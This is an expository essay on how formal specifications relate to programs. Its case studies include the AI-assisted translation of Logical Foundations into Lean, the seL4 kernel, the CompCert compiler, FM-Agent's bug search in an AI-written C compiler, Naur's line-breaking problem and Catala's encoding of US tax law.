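Sometimes an older program already provides an exact specification. If a company moves a program from one language to another, the new program should do what the old one did. Theorem tried to translate the 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and logic whose definitions and theorems are all written in Rocq, into Lean and prove that each translation means the same as the original.

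Theorem's *lf-lean* calls the method a "task-level specification generator". People write one rule for what counts as a correct translation, and a program applies it to each Rocq statement to generate the theorem that the translation must satisfy. The AI writes the Lean version, and another tool converts it back into Rocq so that both versions are in the same language. The AI then proves the theorem, and a grader confirms that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem and relies on no extra assumptions.

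The rule was hard to get right, and a mistake in it would have spoiled all 1,276 specifications. Plain equality is too strict, because Rocq does not count even two copies of the same definition in different files as equal. The usual remedy is to treat two types of data as equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back without losing anything. For theorems, this is far too loose. It makes all true statements equivalent, so "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem therefore also requires the two statements to be built in the same way from equivalent parts.

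AI models translated and proved 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Six very hard statements held up the remaining 39. People spent about 15 hours on those six, and the models then finished the other 33. The original has about 6,000 lines, the translation 25,000 and the proofs 215,000. If the original counts as the specification, the translation is about four times as long as its specification. But the original already existed, so nobody had to write it for this project or write a separate specification for any of the 1,276 tasks.

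Theorem concludes from this that people's work grows in proportion to the amount of code if they review everything the AI writes, but stays the same if they review only the rule, however many programs the AI translates. Theorem expects this to apply to optimisation and to refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). This is the same idea as de Moura's shortcut, in which a slow program specifies a fast one.

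The claim holds up well for the textbook, because the 15 hours went into difficult proofs rather than into deciding what a correct translation was. Better models might not need that help. But the textbook was a favourable case, because its statements are already in Rocq, a language with an exact mathematical meaning, and thousands of readers have worked through them. Ordinary programs usually aren't written in such a language, and many haven't been studied by so many people.

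Python has no precise definition. Its reference manual gives little detail about unusual cases, so in practice Python is whatever CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code, does. In *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang describe how they had agents copy CPython into Lean, function by function. The agents test each copied function against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before they prove anything about it. The copy has reached 613,318 lines, including proofs, and covers 16% of CPython. A specification made this way is no shorter than the program, and tests are the only evidence that the two match.

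Anthropic and Theorem ran into the same difficulty on a smaller scale. As part of their October project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. They then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that 99.95% gave the same results, so roughly 850 did not. These were known edge cases, but somebody had to look at them and decide that they were acceptable.

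The more basic problem is that the old program may be wrong, in which case a proof of equivalence guarantees that the new program has the same faults. While copying CPython, Andrews and Zhang's agents produced 418 reports of bugs in it, about one for every ten of the 4,071 functions that have passed review so far. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

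Somebody has to decide whether to keep each bug, and the choice is not always obvious because other programs may depend on the faulty behaviour. If the developers fix it, the old program no longer specifies the new one at that point, and they have to write down what should happen instead. If bugs keep turning up at the same rate, the number of these decisions grows in proportion to the amount of code, which is the growth that Theorem wanted to avoid. Most of CPython's bugs are small, and the developers could postpone the decisions by first translating the program exactly as it is. Oversight of the translation would then stay constant, but they would still have to oversee the program's behaviour later.

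New features raise the same issue. Theorem argues that much of the work on a growing program consists of changes that preserve what it already does, so the specification of a new feature follows easily from the old specification. This is reasonable for the parts that stay the same, but the specification of what is new cannot come from the old program.

### "Verified", and which properties of what

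Keles advises naming the verified properties instead of calling a whole program "verified". Following that advice also means listing what each proof assumes and leaves open. For one of the 123 libraries, the full statement would be something like "on a RISC-V processor, this harness ends without crashing for every input under 64 MB". Keles credits both Anthropic and Google DeepMind with stating their limitations and their trusted base.

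Calling a whole program "verified" used to do less harm. When researchers called seL4 a verified kernel or CompCert a verified compiler, people assumed that the properties were worth proving, because the researchers had risked years of work and their reputations on them. Reviewers also examined the results, and others built more verified systems on top of them. Even with this scrutiny, both had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by a thousand, and there are not enough experts to examine it all that closely.

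A bug report is much easier to assess than a proof, because anybody can run the program on the reported input and see whether it fails. A proof is meant to show that no input makes the program fail, and a single mistake in the definitions or in the model of the machine can make it worthless.

Keles also doubts that every kind of software has a correct behaviour to prove. A database is like a car's engine, with a clear job that engineers can define mathematically. A user interface is more like the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. Engineers can still prove individual properties of a user interface, which is another reason to name those properties.

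Naming the properties helps only if the names are specific enough. "This harness never crashes" is a true but limited statement about the stream library that Lim and colleagues invented. A programmer who wants to read a stream in two pieces would still have to open the harness to find out that it reads only once.

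## An operating-system kernel and a compiler: specifications of thousands of lines

Researchers specified nearly everything the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler do, not just that they never crash. Those specifications run to thousands of lines.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can affect every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only what needs this access and leaves other jobs, including most device drivers, to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described it at three levels of detail in the verifier Isabelle and proved that each level agrees with the one above it:

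| Level | Original (lines) | In Isabelle (lines) | Proof of agreement with the level above (lines) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abstract specification | – | 4,900 | – |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | 110,000 |
| Program | 8,700 (C) | 15,000 | 55,000 |

Libraries and generated proofs bring the total to about 200,000 lines. The C code is 1.8 times as long as the abstract specification, but the two are in different notations. When a tool translates the C code into Isabelle, the notation of the specification, it grows to 15,000 lines, three times the length of the specification.

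The specification also took less time to write, about four person-months, whereas designing, programming and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, more than six times as long. Most of that time went into the Haskell version, which contains the design. Working from that version, the programmers then wrote the C in about two months, half as long as the specification took.

But the first draft of the specification was not right. While proving that the upper two levels agree, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. Roughly half of these changes corrected mistakes in the design or the algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

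### One system call at three levels

Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. One of them, yield, hands the processor back to the scheduler, which chooses the thread that runs next. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that the kernel can pause and resume.) In the abstract specification, the scheduler looks roughly like this:

```
either: thread = any runnable thread
        switch to thread
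or:     switch to the idle thread
```

The idle thread does no useful work. It exists so that the processor has something to run when no other thread is ready. The executable specification describes how the kernel makes its choice:

```
for each priority p, from highest to lowest:
    for each thread t in the queue for p:
        if t is runnable: switch to t and stop
        else: remove t from the queue
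switch to the idle thread
```

The C program does the same with an array of queues and pointers to threads. It also has to keep the queues up to date, for example by moving a thread from one queue to another when its priority changes. The abstract scheduler doesn't need queues, since it can pick any runnable thread.

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. Suppose thread A has priority 5, thread B has priority 3, and both are runnable. The abstract specification allows the kernel to run A, B or the idle thread. The executable specification allows only A, so the C program has to run A. One proof shows that the C program refines the executable specification, and another shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Together, they show that the C program refines the abstract specification.

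A kernel handles an unlimited number of system calls, so the proof has to work one step at a time. The team first defined when the states of two levels match. For example, seL4 records which permissions derive from which others, using a tree in the abstract specification and a linked list in the executable one. The tree and the list match if they hold the same information. The team then proved that whenever the lower level takes a step from a matching state, the upper level can take a step that makes the states match again. This argument works like a loop invariant, with system calls in place of iterations. Between calls, the model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can access, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

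The abstract scheduler permits the idle thread to run even when other threads are waiting, so a kernel that always ran the idle thread would meet this part of the specification, although no other program could ever run. Klein and colleagues left the choice open on purpose, so that the lower levels could settle the scheduling policy. The proof that the real kernel follows priorities therefore relies on the 13,000-line executable specification, because the 4,900-line abstract one doesn't set that policy.

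The second proof, between the executable specification and the C program, uncovered 144 defects in the code. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already uncovered 16 others. Many of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the hardware returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but the C code compared the result with 0.

According to Klein and colleagues, the proof guarantees that the kernel never crashes and that every system call returns. In 2009 it assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. A later proof about the compiled kernel removed the assumption about the compiler.

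### Short security theorems

The abstract specification of the seL4 kernel is 4,900 lines long. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) says that reading this specification is not enough to be convinced that seL4 enforces its security properties, such as keeping programs apart. The team therefore stated these properties separately and proved that they follow from the specification.

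In seL4, a program may use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it, a token that the kernel keeps on the program's behalf. One of the security theorems, authority confinement, puts a limit on what programs can acquire:

```
requires: policy p is well formed
requires: no thread has more authority than p allows
ensures:  after any kernel call, no thread has more authority
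          than p allows
```

The policy sorts threads and objects into labelled groups and lists which of eight kinds of access, such as read, write and send, each group has to the others. A well-formed policy gives every group full authority over itself, does not let one group pass authority to another, and does not give the running thread complete control over another group. The theorem would be false without the ban on passing authority, because one program could legitimately hand a new capability to another.

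Suppose thread 1 sends a message to thread 2, which is waiting for it. The kernel then changes thread 2's status from "blocked" to "running", so thread 1 has caused a change in thread 2's record without holding any capability for thread 2. The definition of authority has to count this change as a normal effect of being allowed to send a message.

Klein and colleagues estimate that proving the security theorems about the abstract specification, instead of the C code, reduced the effort at least tenfold. The refinement proof then extends the results to the C code. A user who wants to confine an untrusted program can read the short theorem and its definitions without judging what the specification's 4,900 lines say about every system call.

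The short theorem can't replace the long specification, though. A kernel that refused every request would satisfy authority confinement, because authority would never change. Only the full specification rules out such a kernel. People who write programs for seL4 also need the full specification to learn what each call does.

The full specification was also too loose for one of the security proofs. It let user programs change any memory accessible to users, which was harmless for proving that the kernel behaved correctly. To prove that one program cannot learn another's secrets, the team needed to know which memory each program could reach, so it had to make the specification stricter and prove again that the lower levels matched it.

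### Contracts for internal functions

The seL4 team designed the kernel with verification in mind and could change the code when a proof became difficult. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, describe verifying parts of PikeOS, a commercial microkernel used in aircraft, whose code they could not change. They concluded that specification had become the bottleneck.

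They used VCC, a verifier that reads C code together with annotations written by the programmer. One example is a function that returns the smallest number in an array. Its annotations are almost the same as the specification for the largest number in a list, plus a precondition that the current thread can use the array's memory. If the annotations are sufficient, VCC finds the proof automatically.

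Like KeY in the TimSort proof, VCC checks each function separately, so even internal functions need a precondition and a postcondition, together called a contract. When one function calls another, VCC relies only on the called function's contract.

These contracts are hard to get right because each must say enough to verify the function's callers without making the function itself too hard to verify. For example, an internal function might remove the first thread from a queue and return it. If its contract stated only that the returned thread had been in the queue, VCC could not verify a caller that relies on the other threads staying there, because a function that emptied the queue would satisfy the same contract. A contract that described every detail of the queue would be enough to verify the caller but would take more work to prove. In PikeOS, many small functions share the same data,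 so the programmer has to consider several contracts at once. The wording also matters, because one of two equivalent contracts for a square-root function can be much more useful to the verifier than the other.

Baumann and colleagues report the length of the annotations in three projects. A simple hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer, needed 7,700 tokens of annotations for 2,500 tokens of C, or about three tokens of annotation per token of C. A token is a single name, number or symbol. For Hyper-V, Microsoft's much larger hypervisor, the maximum was three lines of annotation per line of code. For part of the PikeOS memory manager, it was five.

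These figures include text that the seL4 team would not count as specification. The annotations contain loop invariants and hints for the prover, which in Isabelle would be part of the proof. The seL4 team needed invariants too, and proved more than 150 of them, for example that a thread must be waiting for a reply whenever another program holds permission to send it one. Proving them took about 80% of the effort on the first refinement step. VCC users write no separate proof, so nearly all their work appears as annotations, and much of the "specification" bottleneck is work that the seL4 team would have called proof.

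As with TimSort, a user of the kernel can ignore the internal contracts. But VCC did not distinguish annotations that stated requirements from those that only helped the proof. Baumann and colleagues wanted the two kept apart, because anyone who certifies an aircraft has to know exactly which requirements have been verified.

Stating the requirements was difficult as well. The PikeOS manual describes a system call that sets the current thread's priority and returns the previous one, but the kernel can interrupt the call partway through. Suppose a thread with priority 10 asks for priority 20, and during the interruption another thread changes the first thread's priority to 15. The call could then return 15, although the priority was 10 when the thread made the request. The manual doesn't mention this case, but a formal specification has to define what the call returns.

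Where the documentation had gaps, the team could draft annotations by reading the code, but Baumann and colleagues warn that this can copy the code's mistakes into the specification.

### A compiler's theorem in one sentence

A compiler translates a program from one language into another, usually from a programming language into processor instructions. Its specification can be a single sentence: the compiled program behaves as the source program does. CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C, comes with a proof in Coq (now Rocq) that it meets this specification. Engineers have used CompCert to compile flight-control software.

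Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, states the theorem more carefully. For a source program S and compiled code C, it amounts to:

```
requires: S never does anything its language leaves undefined
requires: compile(S) = ok(C)
ensures:  every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S
```

A behaviour records whether the program finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, together with its input and output. The postcondition is again refinement, which does not require S and C to have the same set of behaviours, because a source language can leave some choices to the compiler. The C language, for instance, does not always fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so the compiler may pick any permitted order.

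The first precondition is there to allow optimisation. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a good compiler removes the division, so the compiled program no longer goes wrong. This is an improvement, but it would contradict a theorem stating that the compiled program goes wrong whenever the source does.

The second precondition allows the compiler to reject programs. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified. Testing is needed to determine whether CompCert accepts the programs that people actually write.

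CompCert's theorem is stricter than some users need. Suppose a client asks for a program that prints a prime number, and the source program prints 7. A compiled program that printed 11 would still satisfy the client, but the theorem rules it out. This strictness lets the theorem apply to every source program, whatever its author wanted it to do.

Leroy proved the theorem in the easier direction, by showing that every behaviour of a safe source program is also a behaviour of the compiled one. Assembly code has only one behaviour for given inputs, so the compiled program has no others.

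### The length of two language definitions

The sentence is short because it leaves "behaviour" undefined, and most of the specification consists of defining what every instruction of both languages does. Leroy's 2009 back-end, the later part of the compiler, translates a simple language, Cminor, into assembly code for PowerPC processors. Of its 37,570 lines, 3,718 (10%) are specifications, nearly all of them definitions of languages, and 5,382 (14%) are compiler code in Coq, so the code is about 1.4 times as long as the specifications. Most of the rest is proof and the statements of lemmas.

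That ratio is low partly because the back-end translates in stages, through six intermediate languages. The proof needs a definition of each, but none of these languages appears in the final theorem. If the specification included only the definitions of Cminor and PowerPC assembly, with the parts that all the languages share, it would be 1,194 lines long and the ratio would rise to 4.5. But those definitions rely on definitions of numbers and memory, 850 lines of which Leroy's figures count as compiler code. Moving these lines to the specification would lower the ratio to 2.2.

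Cminor is also not C. The theorem for the whole compiler needs a definition of C itself, which is a larger language.

The length of a compiler's specification depends on the source and target languages, not on how sophisticated the translation is. A new optimisation adds code and proof but leaves the theorem and the definitions of the two languages unchanged. The ratio should therefore rise as a compiler becomes more sophisticated, as it did for sorting when TimSort replaced insertion sort. CompCert optimises only lightly. In Leroy's tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimisation level.

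CompCert also separates finding an answer from checking it. One hard task for a compiler is deciding which values to keep in the processor's few registers, its fastest storage. An unverified program searches for a good assignment, and a verified checker rejects any assignment that would change what the compiled program does. As with certificates for factoring, nobody has to prove the search program correct. Leroy considers the method attractive as long as the checker is smaller and simpler than the program whose output it checks.

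### Faults around the proof

Csmith, a tool from 2011, generates random C programs to find compiler bugs. For example, a tester can compile each program with two compilers and compare the results. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. GCC and LLVM are much larger and do more, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference, but finding no bugs in the verified parts is still strong evidence for the proof.

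Csmith's developers did find a fault elsewhere in an early version of CompCert. The compiler produced a PowerPC instruction with a number too large to fit in it. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything the proof assumes, in CompCert and in two extended versions. They found no faults in the verified parts. Most of the known faults were in the last step, where unproved code turns CompCert's internal list of instructions into text for the assembler. In one of the extended versions, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. The mistake went unnoticed for some time because few programs need that instruction.

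Other faults were in the specification. Some entries in CompCert's definition of assembly language stand for several real instructions, and the definition lists the registers that these instructions may overwrite. The list was incomplete for several processors. This did no damage, because CompCert never kept anything important in the omitted registers. But a common optimisation for functions that call no other functions leaves the return address in its register instead of saving it to memory. If somebody had added this optimisation to CompCert, a compiled program could have overwritten the address and returned to the wrong place on two types of processor. Coq would have accepted its correctness proof, because the proof would have relied on the incomplete list.

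CompCert also assumes that a request for more memory always succeeds. An optimisation could therefore be proved correct and still remove a programmer's check for running out of memory. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does this.

Mistakes can also arise before the proved part of the compiler begins. One C program declared an array `t` of three characters, then inside its main function declared a second `t` of four characters and, on the same line, a third array with the size of `t`. By the C standard, the third array has four characters, but CompCert gave it three because an unproved step matched `t` to the first array.

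Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that the best way to make CompCert more trustworthy is to compare its definition of assembly language with real processors. They note that academics often focus on eliminating two other things CompCert relies on: the axioms (statements accepted without proof) that connect it to unproved code, and the tool that turns Coq code into an executable program. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by either.

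seL4 is written in C and CompCert compiles C, but each team wrote its own formal definition of the language. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, as saying that nobody could be certain the two definitions agree. If they differ on some instruction that seL4 uses, CompCert's theorem could hold and the compiled kernel could still violate seL4's specification. Heiser preferred to compile the kernel with GCC and prove that the result matches the seL4 team's own definition of C.

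### A C compiler written by Claude

In 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler that Claude Code had written. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) calls it CCC, for "Claude's C Compiler", and counts 143,000 lines of code in 4,957 functions. CCC supports several versions of the C standard and several types of processor, and has its own optimiser and linker. Its developers had tested individual parts with unit tests and the parts together with integration tests.

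Ding and colleagues searched it for bugs with FM-Agent, which has a language model write a precondition and a postcondition for every function. These are in English, so no verifier can use them. Instead, the model reasons through each function's code, a block at a time, and flags places where the result might not meet the postcondition. It then has up to ten attempts to write a C program that triggers the suspected bug. FM-Agent reports only the bugs it triggers.

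A specification drafted from faulty code can contain the same fault, as Baumann and colleagues had warned. CCC has a function that decides whether a word is one of C's reserved keywords. To save time, it first rejects any word that does not begin with one of 16 characters. The list lacks the letter n, so the function rejects `nullptr`, a keyword in the newest version of C. When Claude Code wrote a specification from the function alone, it included the 16 characters as a requirement. FM-Agent instead starts from the functions that call this one and from knowledge of the C standard. Its specification required the function to recognise all the standard keywords, which exposed the mistake.

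FM-Agent found 339 new bugs in CCC. Of these, 111 produced incorrect code in the compiler's intermediate language, 68 led to wrong output when the compiled program ran, 39 caused missing or incorrect error messages, and 14 made the compiler crash or hang. Where the compiled program gave a wrong result without crashing, FM-Agent compared that result with GCC's, so an existing compiler served as part of the specification.

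A simpler version of FM-Agent, which wrote specifications from the code alone, found only 57 bugs. It also skipped the step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better specifications.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that FM-Agent cannot guarantee correctness, so a function in which it reports no bug may still have one. Verifying seL4's C code uncovered about 17 defects per thousand lines, while FM-Agent found between two and three per thousand in CCC. The lower figure does not show that CCC was better written, because the seL4 proof had to account for every difference between the code and its specification, whereas FM-Agent reports only suspected bugs that it can trigger.

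A proof like CompCert's would rule out most of the 179 bugs, about half the total, that produced incorrect code or wrong output. It would not have ruled out the `nullptr` bug, because CompCert's theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a verified compiler may still reject a valid program. To prevent that, somebody would have to specify which programs the compiler must accept, including a complete list of keywords.

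## A text formatter: a specification as hard to write as the program

The specifications of seL4 and CompCert are long because kernels and compilers do a lot. Breaking text into lines is a smaller job, yet computer scientists kept returning to its specification from 1969 to 1985.

Naur (1969), in *Programming by action clusters*, described a way to build programs out of small groups of statements that the programmer derives from the requirements. The example was a text of words with blanks or newline characters between them. Three rules governed how to divide it into lines:

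- A line may end only where the text has a blank or a newline.
- Each line must be as full as possible.
- No line may have more than MAXPOS characters.

MAXPOS is the line length the user wants. Naur published these rules with an Algol 60 program and a proof that the program followed them.

The program below does the same job as Naur's. It is much like one on *Word wrap*, a Rosetta Code wiki page that collects solutions in many programming languages.

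```
words = split(text)
if words is empty: return ""
out = words[0]
room = MAXPOS - length(out)
for each later word w:
    if length(w) + 1 > room:
        out = out + newline + w
        room = MAXPOS - length(w)
    else:
        out = out + blank + w
        room = room - length(w) - 1
return out
```

Here `room` is the number of characters still free on the current line, and the 1 allows for the blank before the next word. The program adds each word to the current line if it fits and otherwise starts a new line.

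### Seven errors in a program with a proof

In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart wanted to improve how programmers choose tests, but first they had to defend testing itself. Dijkstra and others objected that tests can reveal bugs but never show that none remain, so only a proof could show that a program is correct. Goodenough and Gerhart replied by looking for mistakes in programs with published proofs, and found seven in Naur's program.

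One of the seven was that the rules don't cover several blanks in a row. Another was that the program never stopped unless the text contained a word too long for a line. Meyer (1985), in *Etapes sur le chemin du genie logiciel*, thought this behaviour could be defended. The software that drives a printer also takes in characters and puts out lines for as long as it runs, and Naur's program could be of the same kind. But Naur's rules didn't specify whether the program should stop, so nobody could tell from them whether the endless loop was an error.

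Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a new specification in English, about four times as long as Naur's. It defines a word as a nonempty sequence of characters other than blanks and newlines, and a break as one or more blanks or newlines. The output must contain the same words as the input, with each break reduced to a single blank or newline. Each line must hold as many words as possible without exceeding MAXPOS characters, and a word longer than MAXPOS must cause an "error exit". Goodenough and Gerhart revised this specification for a later version of the paper and added a footnote about the difficulty of making it precise.

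### What Meyer found in the rewrite

Meyer chose the rewrite as an example because its authors had taken so much care over it. Meyer had a list of seven common defects in requirements documents, and found six of them in its 26 lines:

- Noise is text that adds no information. The rewrite uses "nonempty sequence" and then, a line later, "one or more" for the same idea, so readers have to work out that there is no difference.
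- Silence is a missing requirement. A variable called Alarm must be true after an error, but nothing fixes its value when there is no error.
- Overspecification puts part of a solution into the problem. The input has to end with a special character, ET, only because Naur's version of Algol 60 could not detect the end of a file. The output has no ET, so another program that relied on the same convention could not read it.
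- A contradiction occurs where the input ends with ET but may also have a "trailing" break, which ought to be at the end too.
- An ambiguity lies in the requirement that the output be correct up to "the point of an error". That point could be the last letter that fits or the end of the last complete word.
- A forward reference uses a term before defining it. ET appears three times before its definition.

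(The seventh defect, wishful thinking, is a requirement that nobody could realistically check a solution against.)

Some of this is pedantic, as Meyer admitted. Another contradiction he saw, in describing the input as both a stream of characters and a sequence of words, is doubtful. A reader of *On formalism in specifications*, a blog post about Meyer's article, objected that in the rewrite the input only "can be viewed" as words, which is compatible with its being characters.

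The definition of a line is a much worse problem. It makes the limit on line length vacuous, though that limit was the reason for writing the program. In the rewrite, a line is whatever stands between two successive newline characters, so an output with no newlines has no lines, and none can be too long. As long as every word fits within MAXPOS, a program could replace each break with one blank, print a whole novel without a newline and still satisfy the specification.

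### A formal version, longer than the program

Meyer then specified the problem with sets and relations. In outline, the result is:

```
short(a)        = the longest texts one can make from a by deleting
                  characters until no two breaks are neighbours
layouts(b)      = all texts that differ from b only in having a blank
                  for a newline or a newline for a blank
longest_line(c) = the length of the longest stretch of c
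                  that contains no newline

candidates = all texts c in layouts(b), for some b in short(text),
             with longest_line(c) <= MAXPOS

ensures: out is a candidate, and no candidate has fewer newlines
```

In this outline a break is a single blank or newline. Deleting every letter and leaving only one blank would also remove neighbouring breaks, so the definition of `short` selects the longest texts without them. These texts keep all the words and exactly one blank or newline from each gap.

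Meyer's full version has 15 definitions, several of them spread over many lines, and it relies on general notions such as "subsequence" that are defined separately. The program has 12 lines and relies on `split`. Even if each definition counts as one line, the specification is longer than the program, and the ratio of program length to specification length is only 0.8. This is a practical example of the earlier point that describing all acceptable outputs can take more space than a program that produces one.

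Followed literally, the specification would be a generate-and-test program, which Meyer noted would be inefficient. A paragraph with 100 gaps between words has 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10³⁰, before the length limit rules any out.

### Decisions hidden in twelve lines

"As full as possible" is harder to specify than it looks. One of Meyer's examples is the text WHO WHAT WHEN with a MAXPOS of 10. The three words need 13 characters with their blanks, so they don't fit on one line, but there are two ways to fit them on two:

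```
WHO WHAT          WHO
WHEN              WHAT WHEN
```

If the rule applies to each line in turn, starting from the top, only the left layout is correct, because WHAT would have fitted after WHO. If the rule means that the whole text should take up as few lines as possible, both are correct. Meyer suspected that Goodenough and Gerhart had intended the lines to be filled in order, but formalised the other reading. A program that fills lines from the bottom up therefore satisfies Meyer's specification, although Naur would probably have considered its output wrong. To require the left layout, one could replace the condition about the fewest newlines with:

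```
ensures: no line has room for a blank and the first word
         of the next line
```

The 12-line program makes this choice simply by going through the words from left to right and starting a new line only when it has to.

People who care about appearance may want neither rule. Take the text NEVER SEND ME ANYTHING, again with a limit of 10:

```
NEVER SEND        NEVER
ME                SEND ME
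ANYTHING          ANYTHING
```

The program prints the left layout, but the right one is more even. Rosetta Code gives extra credit for a program that does better than simply filling each line, and asks for an example where the results differ. The formatter fmt, whose source code CentOS distributes, gives each line a penalty equal to the square of the number of characters by which it misses a target width. With a target of 10, the penalties for the first two lines total 0 + 64 = 64 on the left and 25 + 9 = 34 on the right. fmt also adds a fixed penalty for every line, equal to that for missing the target by seven characters, and another for a line that ends after the first word of a sentence. According to a comment in the code, one of the formulas "may need tuning". A complete specification of this kind of layout would have to include the formulas, so that part of it would be as long as the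 corresponding code.

Someone also has to decide what happens to words longer than a line. The program prints them in full, past the limit, because its comparison only determines which line a word goes on. It could instead split the word or, as Goodenough and Gerhart required, report an error. Meyer's specification has no acceptable output for a text with such a word, and Meyer left error handling to a separate specification.

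The program discards repeated blanks with a single word, `split`. But `split` also discards blanks at the start and end of the text, and Meyer's specification requires a text that starts with a blank to still start with a blank or a newline after formatting. Making `split` return an empty word there would fix this, but many users would probably rather lose the blank and change the specification. They would certainly object to how both Meyer's version and the rewrite treat paragraphs. Both count the two newlines that make an empty line between paragraphs as one break, so a formatter that obeyed either specification would run all the paragraphs of a book together.

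### The value of writing it twice

A programmer could write those 12 lines without noticing any of these questions. Writing the specification forces somebody to answer them, or at least makes the answers visible to people who might disagree.

Meyer shows how this happened with the definition of a line. To formalise the rewrite's definition, Meyer had to take the maximum distance from one newline to the next. A text without newlines has no such distances, and so no maximum. Meyer therefore stopped defining a line and defined only the maximum line length, as the length of the longest stretch without a newline. The first attempt at this failed too, because a text that is empty or consists only of newlines has no such stretch, so Meyer allowed stretches of length zero. Translated back into English, the requirement became that any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters must include a newline, which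 is shorter than the faulty version and correct.

The formal version also showed the reason for the rule about long words, which Goodenough and Gerhart had introduced before they mentioned the limit on lines. Meyer states as a theorem that a text has an acceptable output exactly when none of its words is longer than MAXPOS. If every word fits, putting a newline in every gap between words gives a layout within the limit. A longer word would exceed the limit in any layout, because newlines can only go in the gaps. The precondition therefore follows from the other requirements.

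Tušil argues in *Formal Verification Requires Writing The Same Code Twice?* that writing both a specification and a program usually doesn't duplicate work, because the two have different content, as they do for sorting. Tušil's example of real duplication is a function that converts text to capitals, where the specification repeats the program's loop in other words. Tušil considers this a sign of poor style, since a standard library function could replace the loop.

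If the specification requires each line to be filled in turn, it nearly duplicates the program, because that condition is almost the same as the program's comparison. But the program uses the room left on the line, while the specification uses the length of the finished line. Suppose the programmer forgets to add 1 for the blank between words. With a limit of 10, the program then puts WHERE NEVER on one line, because WHERE leaves five characters and NEVER has five letters. The finished line has 11 characters, so a proof would fail. The mistake would go unnoticed only if the specification had it too, which is unlikely because the two measurements are different.

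It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from formal notation. Berry and Wing (1984), who advised a company that specified secure systems formally before building them, compared that method with building a prototype first. Both methods had produced good software, and in both, the final implementation was the second time somebody had thought the problem through carefully. They suggested that this second look might matter more than anything else about either method. If they are right, a throwaway program might have exposed many of the same questions about line-breaking. Naur (1985) later took a related view in *Programming as Theory Building*, arguing that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, and that producing the program comes second.

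Meyer wanted the formal specification to accompany an English one, which could then stay short and leave the special cases to the mathematics. Another reader of the blog post thought this was dangerous, because many people will ignore the mathematics and work from the English without noticing its ambiguities.

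## Tax law, network protocols and web pages: where the rules are the specification

Breaking text into lines takes a handful of decisions about blanks, long words and paragraphs, but calculating an income tax takes thousands. Nobody can derive the tax decisions from a general principle, because legislators chose them. Engineers made similar choices for network protocols, and designers make them for web pages.

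### A tax rule and its exception

Catala is a programming language for laws that amount to calculations, such as those on taxes and benefits. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, illustrate it with Section 121 of the US tax code, under which people who sell their home can keep some of the profit tax-free. They must have owned the home, and lived in it, for at least two of the previous five years. Here are the limit on the tax-free profit and the first exception to it, with the statute shortened and the code simplified:

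```
STATUTE                                CODE

(b)(1)     The tax-free profit is      gain_cap = $250,000
           at most $250,000.

(b)(2)(A)  On a joint return, read     exception, if joint_return
           $500,000 for $250,000 if
           - either spouse owned the     and (owned_1 or owned_2)
             home for long enough,
           - both lived there for        and (used_1 and used_2)
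             long enough, and
           - neither made another        and not sold_1
             such sale in the last       and not sold_2:
             two years.                    gain_cap = $500,000
```

Suppose a married couple makes a profit of $600,000 on the sale of their home. Both have lived there for three years, but only one of them owned it. The exception applies, so they pay tax on $100,000 instead of $350,000. If one of them had lived there for only a year, a further paragraph would set their limit at the sum of what each could exclude if unmarried, which is $250,000 for one and nothing for the other.

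Statutes usually start with the general rule and change it in later paragraphs, whereas programmers tend to handle special cases first. Catala keeps the order of the statute, so each piece of code can go directly below the paragraph it translates. The word "exception" gives the second definition priority. Without it, both definitions of `gain_cap` would apply to the couple, and the program would stop with an error.

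The two columns are about equally long, and a cleverer specification would not be much shorter. Unlike the result of sorting, the limit on tax-free profit can only be described by stating the rule. Congress could have picked $300,000, or required both spouses to own the home. A complete specification has to include each choice Congress made, and so does every program that follows the law.

Writing the rule twice still has some of the value it had for line-breaking. The team had to find out how long a year is (a regulation sets it at 365 days) and whether the two years of owning the home must be the same as the two years of living there (they need not be). The team needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to cover about 15% of Section 121, in around 350 lines that include the text of the law.

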